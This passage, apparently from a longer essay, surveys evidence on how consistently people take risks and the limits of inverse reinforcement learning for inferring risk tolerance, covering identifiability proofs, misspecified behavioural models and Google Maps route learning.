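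The size of the stakes may explain part of this. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their limits on two kinds of liability insurance, where far more money is at risk. Households' ranking by risk aversion was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain the result. How much someone worries about a $250 repair bill may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a loss that could ruin them.

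People's choices can also agree across settings for reasons other than their attitude to risk. Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, found that employees who chose a dominated health plan, one that is worse than another available plan, were also more likely to forgo their employer's contributions to their retirement savings. A taste for risk doesn't explain either choice well. A learner that saw the same people make similar choices in both settings might infer a stable risk preference when the common cause was difficulty with financial forms.

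### Questionnaires, games and habits

Insurance and retirement saving are only a small part of how people deal with danger. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about people's general willingness to take risks or their likely behaviour in imagined situations. Nine came from laboratory tasks, mostly with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst. The other eight recorded how often people said they smoked, drank, gambled or did other risky things.

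| Average correlation with | Questionnaires | Laboratory tasks | Reported habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Laboratory tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported habits | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The paid tasks did worst in this study, even though economists often prefer choices with real stakes. Participants' results on one task were only weakly related to their results on another, and when Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the tasks, the ranking looked almost random. The questionnaires were better than the tasks at indicating who smoked or gambled. This may be partly because people also reported their own habits, so someone who likes to seem daring could exaggerate on both.

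The questionnaires and habits did share a common factor, which the researchers call R. Their statistical model explained only 31% of the variation between people, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about a fifth of the total. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their R scores correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. The average correlation was 0.68 for single questionnaires and 0.46 for laboratory tasks.

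R is good evidence that some people stay bolder than others over time, but it only ranks them. Knowing that a delivery rider is in the boldest tenth of the population might help predict whether he smokes, but it would not show how many yuan he would want for accepting one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

### Noise, context or construction

The simplest explanation of this inconsistency is that people have a stable attitude to risk but make random errors in expressing it. They get tired, misread questions and press the wrong button. If so, averaging many measures should reveal what the measures have in common, as it did with R. Random errors could also explain why the health insurance choices of Alcoa's best-paid quarter of employees were more closely related to their investments than those of the lowest-paid quarter, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.03 in one analysis. The best-paid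 employees perhaps made fewer mistakes.

Noise cannot fully explain the low correlations, however. If two laboratory tasks measured exactly the same attitude and each had a retest correlation of 0.46, they should correlate with each other at about 0.46, but the average correlation between tasks was 0.08. Frey and colleagues corrected the individual correlations for unreliability. This raised them substantially but did not close the gap between the tasks and the other measures.

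The Israeli gambles are a stricter test. Under Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of noisy choice, the odds that someone picks one option over another depend on the difference in utility between them. In the first choice, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of 3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which also divides the difference in utility by four and reduces the odds to the fourth root of 4, or about 1.4 to 1. For a group of similar people, the model therefore predicts that 59% will still prefer the chance of 3,000. Only 35% did, which this kind of noise cannot explain because it can shrink a majority towards half but not turn it into a minority.

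Errors need not cancel out across a person's decisions, because the same person may make related mistakes in several of them, as the dominated health plans suggest. If the errors were only random noise, a learner could recover each person's risk tolerance by averaging over enough decisions.

Alternatively, people may have real preferences that differ between settings. This fits the finding that their choices agree closely across similar kinds of insurance but not when the stakes change. Frey and colleagues also found narrower factors than R, for health, money, recreation, traffic and work. People's scores on these were much less stable over six months than their scores on R, so some of these factors may reflect circumstances at the time rather than lasting tastes. But an analyst who is free to define a new context after every surprising choice can make anybody look consistent, so a prediction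 such as the one about the size of stakes is more useful.

A learner could still do well in such a world if it kept a separate estimate for each setting. It might predict choices of deductible from other choices of deductible, or speeds on one road from speeds on a similar road. It would be much less useful to the road-planning agent if it had observed people buying insurance and smoke detectors but never deciding how close to moving traffic to work. Such gaps could be filled by assuming that preferences are the same across settings. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) makes this assumption for three kinds of insurance, to narrow the upper and lower bounds that its data placed on each household's preferences. The assumption is reasonable for similar policies, but the evidence from Alcoa gives little support for extending it to investments,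 let alone to danger on the road.

People may also often have no ready-made answer and construct one when asked. Frey and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why the laboratory tasks gave conflicting results, since each task presents risk differently and may prompt different thoughts. The best evidence comes from cases where only the description changes. Kahneman and Tversky rewrote the second choice in their pair as a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of being eliminated in the first stage, and had to decide beforehand whether, if they survived, they would take 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall chances of winning are again 25% and 20%, but now 78% chose the 3,000. Neither probability weights applied to the final outcomes nor a difference in stakes can explain the change.

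People do not seem to make up their attitudes to risk entirely afresh each time they are asked. R would hardly be so stable over six months if they did, and changing the prices in the Polish survey moved the average VSL by a quarter at most. People probably bring a rough attitude to the question, and the wording has more influence when the trade-off is unfamiliar. Few people have ever had to name a price for one micromort, so a learner should least expect to find a settled preference there.

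To the extent that people construct their answers when asked, an AI system can learn how they respond to each way of presenting a risk, which is useful for prediction, but it cannot recover a risk tolerance that existed beforehand. The problem is worse if the system also designs the questions. For example, a shopping assistant that sells safety equipment decides which products appear first, what they cost and whether the screen mentions lives saved or deaths remaining. If it then infers its customers' risk tolerance from what they buy, its estimate will partly reflect those decisions.

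## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from people who choose consistently?

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot always identify people's preferences, even if they apply one attitude to risk in every setting, never misread a question, and can be observed indefinitely. This is because different preferences can lead consistent people to make exactly the same choices. Under these conditions, a learner could still predict people's choices very well in familiar situations.

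### From choice probabilities to values

The formula behind Boltzmann rationality is the softmax rule:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

P(a | s) is the probability that a person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the action's total value to her, including its immediate reward and the later rewards she expects to follow. The sum runs over every available action b. σ measures how random her choices look. When σ is close to zero, she almost always takes the action with the highest value, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random.

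Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists reached the same formula by a different route. Since the 1980s, economists have used dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Researchers used one such model to estimate Danes' car preferences and predict how they would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Economists assume that people always choose their best option but react to things the observer can't see, while AI researchers more often treat the choice itself as random. For example, a driver might run a red light because a lorry is close behind him or on a whim, and both accounts can give the same probability that he runs it. The two fields therefore face the same problem in inferring preferences from behaviour.

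Taking logarithms shows what the probabilities contain:

ln[P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ

Behaviour reveals only the difference in value between options, divided by σ. The driver at the amber light loses one minute if he stops and takes on a risk of 0.1 micromort if he carries on. If he would give up c minutes to avoid one micromort, stopping is better by 0.1c − 1 minutes. Suppose he stops 88% of the time. The log odds of stopping are then about 2, so (0.1c − 1)/σ = 2. This equation holds if c is 30 and σ is 1 minute, but also if c is 12 and σ is 0.1 minutes. More observations at the same light could not distinguish these two pairs of values, but observations at a light with a two-minute wait could. A driver with the first pair would still stop there 73% of the time, while one with the second would almost never stop.

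The second light settles the question only because the learner has assumed that nothing except minutes and micromorts affects the driver's choices. Without an assumption of this kind, there are too many unknowns. With ten states and two actions in each, a complete record of behaviour gives ten independent probabilities, but the learner has to find 20 rewards, the driver's beliefs and the rate at which he discounts the future.

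Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always fit the data perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. The driver would get −0.13 for stopping and −2.13 for carrying on. But these rewards don't depend on the minutes of waiting or the micromorts of risk, so they can't predict what he would do if the wait doubled.

Economists often deal with the excess of unknowns by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for quitting at zero in their model of people reading serialised fiction. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value can fit behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. A model of dangerous work might set the reward for leaving a job at zero. If a worker would lose her home without the wage, her actual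 reward for leaving is far below zero, and researchers using the model would wrongly conclude that she stays because she is indifferent to danger, when she stays because she needs the money.

### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows σ, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They show that softmax behaviour then determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, which can occur together.

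One is potential shaping. Suppose a learner adds a five-minute penalty to every road that leads onto a bridge and a five-minute bonus to every road that leads off it. A driver who crosses the bridge incurs the penalty and then collects the bonus, so the route is no better or worse than before. If he is going to a house on the bridge, he incurs the penalty whichever way he comes. No record of his trips could show whether the penalty and bonus belong in his reward function, and a planner who took the penalty for a fear of the bridge might be badly mistaken. In general, potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number h(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

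β × h(s′) − h(s)

where β is the discount factor. In the bridge example β is 1, and h is −5 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. For example, a worker might need an extra $1,000 a year to take a noisy job with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. He may count death as a loss of $10 million and not mind the job otherwise, or he may care nothing about the danger and find the noise as bad as losing $1,000. The average loss is $1,000 either way, so he behaves the same.

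As long as the job stays the same, it makes no difference which explanation is right. Skalse and Abate show that all reward functions compatible with softmax behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order in the environment where the learner observed that behaviour. (Someone who always acts optimally reveals less, because her behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.) Some changes to the job also have the same value under both explanations. For example, a $200 pay rise makes the worker $200 better off under either one.

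Two workers who both need an extra $1,000 to take a dangerous, noisy job may respond differently when the danger changes. If the employer halves the risk, the worker who fears death will need only $500, while the one who hates noise will still need $1,000. Dorman raised the same difficulty about the study of Alaskan fishing crews.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner has no guarantee of predicting behaviour correctly once the transition probabilities differ, even slightly and in a single state. An extreme case shows why. Suppose the worker counts death as a loss of $10 trillion and enjoys the job so much that, danger aside, he would pay $999,999,000 a year to do it. The 1 in 10,000 risk costs him $1 billion, so he needs exactly $1,000, like the others. If the risk falls by 1%, he will be willing to pay about $10 million a year to work there. Nobody would take this explanation seriously,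 but we reject it because of what we already believe about people, since it fits everything he did at the old level of risk.

### When beliefs and values are both unknown

So far the worker has known the odds. Suppose instead that he accepts $1,000 a year for an added risk of death that he believes to be q. His choice implies that he values avoiding one expected death at no more than $1,000/q. The same choice therefore implies a bound of $10 million if he believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, and $20 million if he believes it is 1 in 20,000.

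More offers would narrow the bound without solving this problem. If he accepts $1,000 and refuses $990, q multiplied by his value lies between those two amounts. Even an unlimited number of offers for the same job would determine only this product, leaving both q and his value unknown.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then take q from accident records. Rawat and Rust consider rational expectations a strong assumption. They add that newer methods that learn directly from observed transitions, without estimating probabilities, still make this assumption implicitly.

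If a learner already knows what people want, it can instead infer what they believe. Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues did this with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers gave winning a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then use the direction of serves to estimate how each player thought his choice affected his chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. There is no equally obvious reward for a worker who weighs his wages against the risk of death.

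A learner can predict people's choices correctly even when they hold false beliefs that it doesn't know about. Suppose a worker always believes that a job is half as dangerous as it is, and values avoiding one expected death at $20 million. A learner that assumes he knows the odds will put the figure at $10 million, but it will still predict correctly what pay he accepts for any other job, because its two errors cancel. If a safety briefing then tells him the truth, he will ask for $2,000 to take a risk he used to accept for $1,000, and the learner's predictions will be wrong. A regulator that relied on the $10 million figure would also spend only half as much to protect him as he would want if he knew the real danger.

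### Separating the task from the attitude to risk

Most IRL methods assume that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they try to maximise their average total reward. A risk-neutral person may still be terrified of dying, since the reward function can assign death an enormous penalty. She treats a 1% chance of losing 100 points as equal to losing one point for certain. If Kate, the diner who booked the mediocre restaurant, values the fashionable one more than twice as highly, she does not fit this assumption, and a standard learner would wrongly infer that she values it no more than twice as highly.

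Risk neutrality is a popular assumption partly because it keeps the calculations manageable. A risk-neutral person can choose well by looking only at her present state. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example where this seems unrealistic. Someone can take €50 for certain or gamble on €150 or nothing. Many people would probably play safe if they had earned nothing so far, but gamble if they already had €1,000 from an earlier step. A learner that allows for this has to keep track of past earnings, and the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

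Lazzati and Metelli represent a person by two functions. The reward function r describes the task, and a utility function U describes her attitude to risk. She chooses her actions to maximise the average of

U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where H is the number of steps. U applies to the total reward and always rises with it. If its graph is a straight line, she is risk-neutral. If the graph gets flatter, extra reward matters less to her as the total grows, so she avoids risk. If it gets steeper, she seeks risk.

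Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner already knows r and only has to find U. This is reasonable for a game played for money. For the road worker, though, the learner would have to know beforehand how bad death is compared with losing wages or time, which is a large part of what a study of risk tolerance is meant to find out. They acknowledge that learning both functions together is more interesting and more difficult, and leave it for later work.

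Even with r known, many utility functions usually fit. One of their proofs uses a choice between two gambles, which are easier to follow if we read one unit of reward as €100. The first gives equal chances of €0, €25, €75 and €100. The second gives equal chances of €25 and €75. Both are worth €50 on average, and the person takes the first. Her choice shows only that

U(€100) ≥ U(€25) + U(€75)

when U(€0) is zero. A straight line satisfies this condition, and so do the two very different functions that Lazzati and Metelli go on to compare:

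| Total reward | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 |
| €25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| €75 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| €100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

If the second gamble instead offers a 30% chance of €100 and a 70% chance of nothing, its average utility is 0.597 under both functions. The first gamble's average utility is 0.505 under A and 0.7475 under B, so a person with utility A will switch to the second gamble and a person with utility B will not. The learner can't predict whether a person will switch, although it has the exact rewards and probabilities.

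In another example, the transition probabilities stay the same but the rewards change, and two compatible utility functions again lead to different choices. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a policy can be almost perfect under one compatible function and much worse under another, so a system that tries to imitate a person's attitude to risk may fail even in the original environment. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

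Lazzati and Metelli tried their model on 15 people from their laboratory, who said what they would do at each point of a five-step game with monetary rewards. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already earned. This is some evidence against models that ignore past earnings, but it does not confirm expected utility, which the Israeli gambles in the previous section contradict. When the researchers fitted utility functions to the answers, their algorithm worked fastest with very large steps. They think this was partly because many different utility functions fitted each person's behaviour in a single game.

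### Other models of caution

Some researchers model people as judging a prospect by a coherent risk measure instead of the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Such a measure can give extra weight to bad outcomes but must obey certain rules, such as that adding a guaranteed $100 makes a prospect exactly $100 better. Lazzati and Metelli trace the use of these measures in IRL to Majumdar and colleagues in 2017, and mention later work by Cheng and colleagues using conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes.

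Suppose a worker judges a job by its worst 5% of outcomes. If the job carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, death makes up 1 in 500 of those outcomes, so it counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average. If he wants $1,000 to take the risk, he must be treating death as a loss of $500,000, whereas a risk-neutral worker who wants the same $1,000 must be treating it as a loss of $10 million.

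If we ignore the effect of the payments on their wealth, the two workers would ask for the same pay at any risk of death up to 5%. At 10%, the first would want $500,000 and the second $1 million. Hardly any job is that dangerous, so we could not use their payslips to tell the workers apart. This would not matter to the road-planning agent, because it deals with small risks and both workers have a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, but it would matter to a doctor who wanted to predict whether they would agree to a dangerous operation.

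Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also use measures of this general type, but combine them with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses. An outcome y counts as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point y₀, and its value is

v(y) = k₊ × (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for a gain

v(y) = −k₋ × (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for a loss

If k₋ is larger than k₊, the person is loss-averse. If the two exponents ζ are below 1, the person avoids risk when they stand to gain and seeks it when they stand to lose. In the learning algorithm, y at each step is the difference between the actual outcome and the one the person expected. Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on a simple grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers facing price changes, which they built from a company's prices and travel times.

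A reference point could matter a lot for the Chinese delivery riders. Suppose a rider compares his arrival time with the platform's limit, and minds a minute of lateness twice as much as he enjoys a minute to spare. A shortcut saves five minutes but adds one micromort, which he minds as much as losing eight spare minutes. He will refuse the shortcut when he is well ahead of the limit, but take it when he is more than five minutes late, because the five minutes saved are then worth as much to him as ten spare minutes. A learner that left out the reference point would infer two different tolerances for danger. A learner that included it would still have to determine whether he was comparing himself with the limit, with his usual time or with the other riders.

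Ratliff and Mazumdar's model has only a few parameters, each with a clear meaning, so it should need less data than a model in which U can be any increasing function. However, it assumes more about how people think. With either approach, researchers must specify what form a person's caution takes before they can infer it.

### Learning from several environments

Observing the same person in a second environment may rule out some of the explanations that fit his behaviour in the first. If the worker who needs $1,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000 needs $1,500 when the risk is 2 in 10,000 and nothing else about the job has changed, he needs $500 for the extra risk, so his VSL is $5 million. The other $500 of the original payment must compensate him for something else, such as the noise.

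Rawat and Rust cite a general result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that observing someone in two environments determines her rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices, if the transition probabilities differ enough between the two. The learner must know these probabilities, and the person's rewards must be the same in both environments.

Finding a utility function U can take many more environments. Suppose a learner offers someone a choice between €50 for certain and a chance p of €100, and varies p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 70%, U(€50) is 0.7 times U(€100). Repeating the procedure for other amounts would trace out U one point at a time. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the learner can identify U uniquely if it knows all the optimal deterministic policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities. Nobody could collect such data,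 and a handful of environments will normally only narrow the set of compatible functions.

The environments also have to differ in the right way. Observing more choices among ordinary jobs would not distinguish the worker who looks at the worst 5% of outcomes from the risk-neutral one. Changing the risk would not identify the worker who always believes it is half its true size, because his estimate would change in proportion. To identify him, the learner would need to observe him when he knew the odds, or ask him what he thought they were.

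It may be hard to observe the same person in several suitable environments, because researchers can't assign people to dangerous jobs for an experiment. The airport crossings in Sierra Leone come fairly close to this design, since they offered the same travellers different combinations of price, speed and danger. Combining very different settings, such as the Alcoa employees' insurance and investments, is more likely to mislead, because a learner that assumes people have the same attitude to risk in every setting may estimate an attitude that none of the employees has.

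Models of this kind sometimes predict correctly in new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group. A successful test like this supports the model's assumptions for similar changes, but it does not guarantee that every part of the inferred preference is right.

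### Route choices in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of had the more modest aim of recommending routes that travellers would choose. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) treats road segments as states and turns as actions. The model was trained on 110 million trips, and its final reward function had 360 million parameters. Most of these were adjustments for individual road segments, added to what the model learned from general features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

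The fastest route exactly matched the one the driver took in 38.9% of test trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward function reached 49.6%. This is a strict test, since one different turn counts as a failure.

None of this required a unique reward function. Barnes and colleagues say that several reward functions can produce the same routes, and that IRL methods select one by imposing extra conditions. The choice doesn't matter to a traveller who only wants directions. The penalty and bonus on the bridge, for example, would make the reward function look quite different but leave the best route between any two places unchanged.

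The task also suits IRL unusually well. In the model, the outcome of each action is certain, so a driver who turns left always arrives on the road to the left. Only the destination changes from trip to trip, and the learned rewards for the roads carry over. A new speed limit or a safer type of car would be a harder test, because it could change why drivers prefer one road to another.

Lazzati and Metelli's work suggests a further limit on what these data could show about risk. They prove that when no chance is involved, a person's utility function has no effect on her behaviour, because the route with the highest total reward also has the highest utility. Drivers may well avoid some roads because they fear crashing, but a model without crashes can represent that fear only as part of a fixed dislike of the road, combined with dislike of its potholes, tolls and ugly scenery. The learner could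 not infer from that combined dislike how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid one micromort.

Barnes and colleagues found that reward models trained in one region predicted less well in others, and interpreted this as evidence of local preferences. Some of the difference could equally come from local facts that the map omits or gets wrong. They accept that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after removing poor-quality trips from the data.

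An inferred reward can correct an error in the model's data without reflecting what people value. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map had marked as private property because of a large gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and people drove through regularly. The learned model corrected the route by placing a large positive reward on that stretch of road. This improved the directions, but read literally, the reward would mean that drivers enjoyed going through the gate. If a model that did include crashes overstated the danger of a popular road, a similar correction could look like a taste for danger.

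## Can a learner tell a tolerance for risk from a mistake?

A learner can be unsure what people want even when they choose consistently. People also make mistakes, so the learner could also explain any choice as a mistake. Suppose Tom makes a ten-mile drive every day without fastening his seat belt. Fastening it would bother him about as much as losing ten cents and would lower his chance of dying on the trip by 0.05 micromort. If he knew this and acted on it, leaving the belt off would show that he values avoiding one micromort at less than $2, which implies a VSL below $2 million.

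But Tom may have misjudged the danger. If he thinks the belt removes only 0.005 micromort, he will leave it off even if he would pay $10 to avoid one micromort, because the protection seems worth only five cents. Or he may know the odds, care just as much about his life, and forget to put it on. Accurate information would help him if he misjudges the danger, and a chime would help him if he forgets, but neither would be much use if he cares little about injury.

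We could test both remedies. If Tom buckles up when the car chimes, he had presumably been forgetting, though he may just want to stop the noise. If he buckles up after reading a leaflet about crashes, he may have learned the true risk, or the leaflet may have frightened him into overestimating it. Each test produces more behaviour that the learner has to interpret.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that no amount of such testing is enough by itself. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes everything about how Tom pursues what he wants, such as his beliefs, his memory and his bad habits. A behavioural model is an assumption about the planner. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with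 Tom's policy π if

p(R) = π

In the proof, the learner already knows Tom's whole policy, π, and how the world works, so it knows what he would do in every situation, including with a chime and after any leaflet. Even so, every reward function remains possible. For any reward function R, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns π. Then p(R) = π, so R is consistent with Tom's behaviour. Tom might value a micromort at one dollar or a million dollars, or he might want to be injured.

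An AI system acting on Tom's behalf could not avoid the problem by being cautious. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the system does, it falls short of the best result under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Most of these planners are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Unfortunately, some absurd pairs are very simple once we have the policy:

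| Planner | Reward function | Implication for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and leaves the belt off anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, including leaving the belt off |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst action |

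Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate, and all of them are simple. The shortest program that produces a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, to produce Tom's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into any pair in the table. The program for a degenerate pair can therefore be only slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

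We can do something similar to the explanation we would consider correct, which might be that Tom wants to stay safe but sometimes forgets his belt. We can reverse his reward function, so that he wants to be hurt, and also reverse his planner, so that he pursues the opposite of what he wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour. It needs only a couple of extra minus signs, but an AI system that acted on it would try to injure Tom.

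All this depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of Tom, but this would not solve the problem, because the designer would already have to know that account. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to apply a planner to a reward function, reverse a sign or search for the highest number. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

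### Might the simplest explanation be the right one?

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair, but they only conjecture that the correct pair is noticeably more complex. One of their reasons is that it must specify the size of every bias, such as how far Tom underestimates the danger on short trips and how often he forgets when he is late. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases despite centuries of trying.

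Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objects that these reasons show only that the correct pair is complex. Tom's policy is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it may work by representing what he wants and how he thinks. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few more instructions, so the correct pair would be the simplest.

Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. A physicist explains events by combining laws with initial conditions, but could equally say that the universe began with nothing and that its only law lists everything that later happens. This theory is degenerate in the same way, yet most people still trust Occam's razor in physics.

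Armstrong denies that inferring a person's preferences is like choosing a theory in physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity requires. A physicist could use either theory, because they make the same predictions. But two accounts of Tom that predict the same behaviour could lead an AI system to treat him in opposite ways. Kokotajlo answers that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that merely lists events is useless for that.

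Armstrong also argues that the correct pair contains information about Tom's biases that his policy lacks, so it should need a longer program unless a short one can calculate the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo replies that this assumes the point in dispute, since the shortest program for the policy may already represent the biases. Neither has a proof, and Kokotajlo himself doubts that Occam's razor is sufficient.

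The conjecture may therefore be false, but a learner would still have a problem if the correct pair were only slightly simpler than the alternatives. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program. If the reversed account of Tom is five bits longer than the correct one, the learner considers it 1/32 as likely. Observing him for longer cannot lower that ratio, because both accounts predict the same actions. The learner would therefore continue to see about a 3% chance that Tom wants to be hurt, which is far too high for a system that controls his brakes.

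We can rule out the reversed account by assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption, a judgement about which actions express a person's preferences and which are mistakes, and it does not follow from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. But this one does little to help a learner tell whether Tom is careless, misinformed or forgetful.

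### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In practice, IRL researchers choose one behavioural model instead of having the system search through every possible planner, and they hope that the model is close enough to the truth. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how close it has to be. Suppose the learner assumes model f, but the person behaves according to g. They call f robust to this error if a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

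If a learner assumes that people always choose optimally, any error they make can lead it to the wrong conclusion. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, a model of noisy choice, will still identify the best policies correctly if, in every situation, the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose Tom wants to wear his seat belt and always fastens it when he remembers. If he forgets on 40% of trips, the learner correctly infers that he would rather wear it, but if he forgets on 60%, it infers the opposite. Even at 40%, his preference looks weak, however much he values his life.

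Under Boltzmann rationality, the noisiness of the choices is the only thing the learner can safely get wrong and still get the whole ranking right. That error can still spoil an estimate of risk tolerance, as it did for the driver at the amber light, whose inferred price for one micromort depended on the assumed noise.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the learner is wrong about either quantity by any amount, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At 0.5, two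 reward functions are almost unrelated. The relevant transition probabilities are those the person plans with, so a learner that takes them from accident statistics makes this kind of error whenever Tom misjudges the danger.

This is a worst-case result, which allows for reward functions as strange as that of the worker who counted death as a loss of $10 trillion. If the learner considers only simple trade-offs between bother and danger, and Tom underestimates the belt's benefit by 10%, the inferred VSL will be 10% too low. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one is still among them.

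They also prove that no behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards is robust to small errors in the observed policy. Someone who is almost indifferent to seat belts might wear one on 51% of trips or on 49%, so a small sampling error could reverse the inferred preference. However, their distance measure does not account for the strength of a preference, so this reversal counts as a complete failure even though the person would hardly mind.

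*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic. It gives an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, with simpler versions of that limit for people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how their actions work. It also reports encouraging results from simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing computer game. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and relies on a technical condition that may not hold in practice. The optimistic results may apply to the restricted problem of pricing a micromort, but only if someone justifies the restrictions.

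### Modelling a bias or learning it

If Tom's errors follow a pattern, the learner could include that pattern in its behavioural model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this on simulated people, because researchers cannot look up a real person's true reward function to check the learner's answer. Some of the simulated people were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and others were short-sighted or averse to losses.

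When the learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias helped a lot. Even when the learner had the strength of the bias wrong, in many cases it did better than with the noise model. So if Tom is too optimistic about crashes, a rough model of his optimism should be more useful than an exact model of random slips.

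A bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave each driver one of four reward functions, which differed in how heavily they rewarded speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so the learner found out almost nothing about their reward functions. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those with a high reward for speed behaved differently from the rest, so the learner gained about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

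Tom's lapses could be informative in a similar way. If he always wore his belt, we would know only that a micromort is worth at least $2 to him. If he forgets less often on roads he considers dangerous, the pattern of his lapses is evidence of how much the danger matters to him. But the learner can use that evidence only if it knows how his forgetting depends on what is at stake.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around small grids to reach rewards and avoid penalties. One overconfident person underestimated her chance of slipping and so took dangerous short cuts. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and tested it under several assumptions. They measured how much of the maximum reward someone would obtain by following the inferred reward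 function perfectly, and how often the learner correctly predicted the person's actions on new grids.

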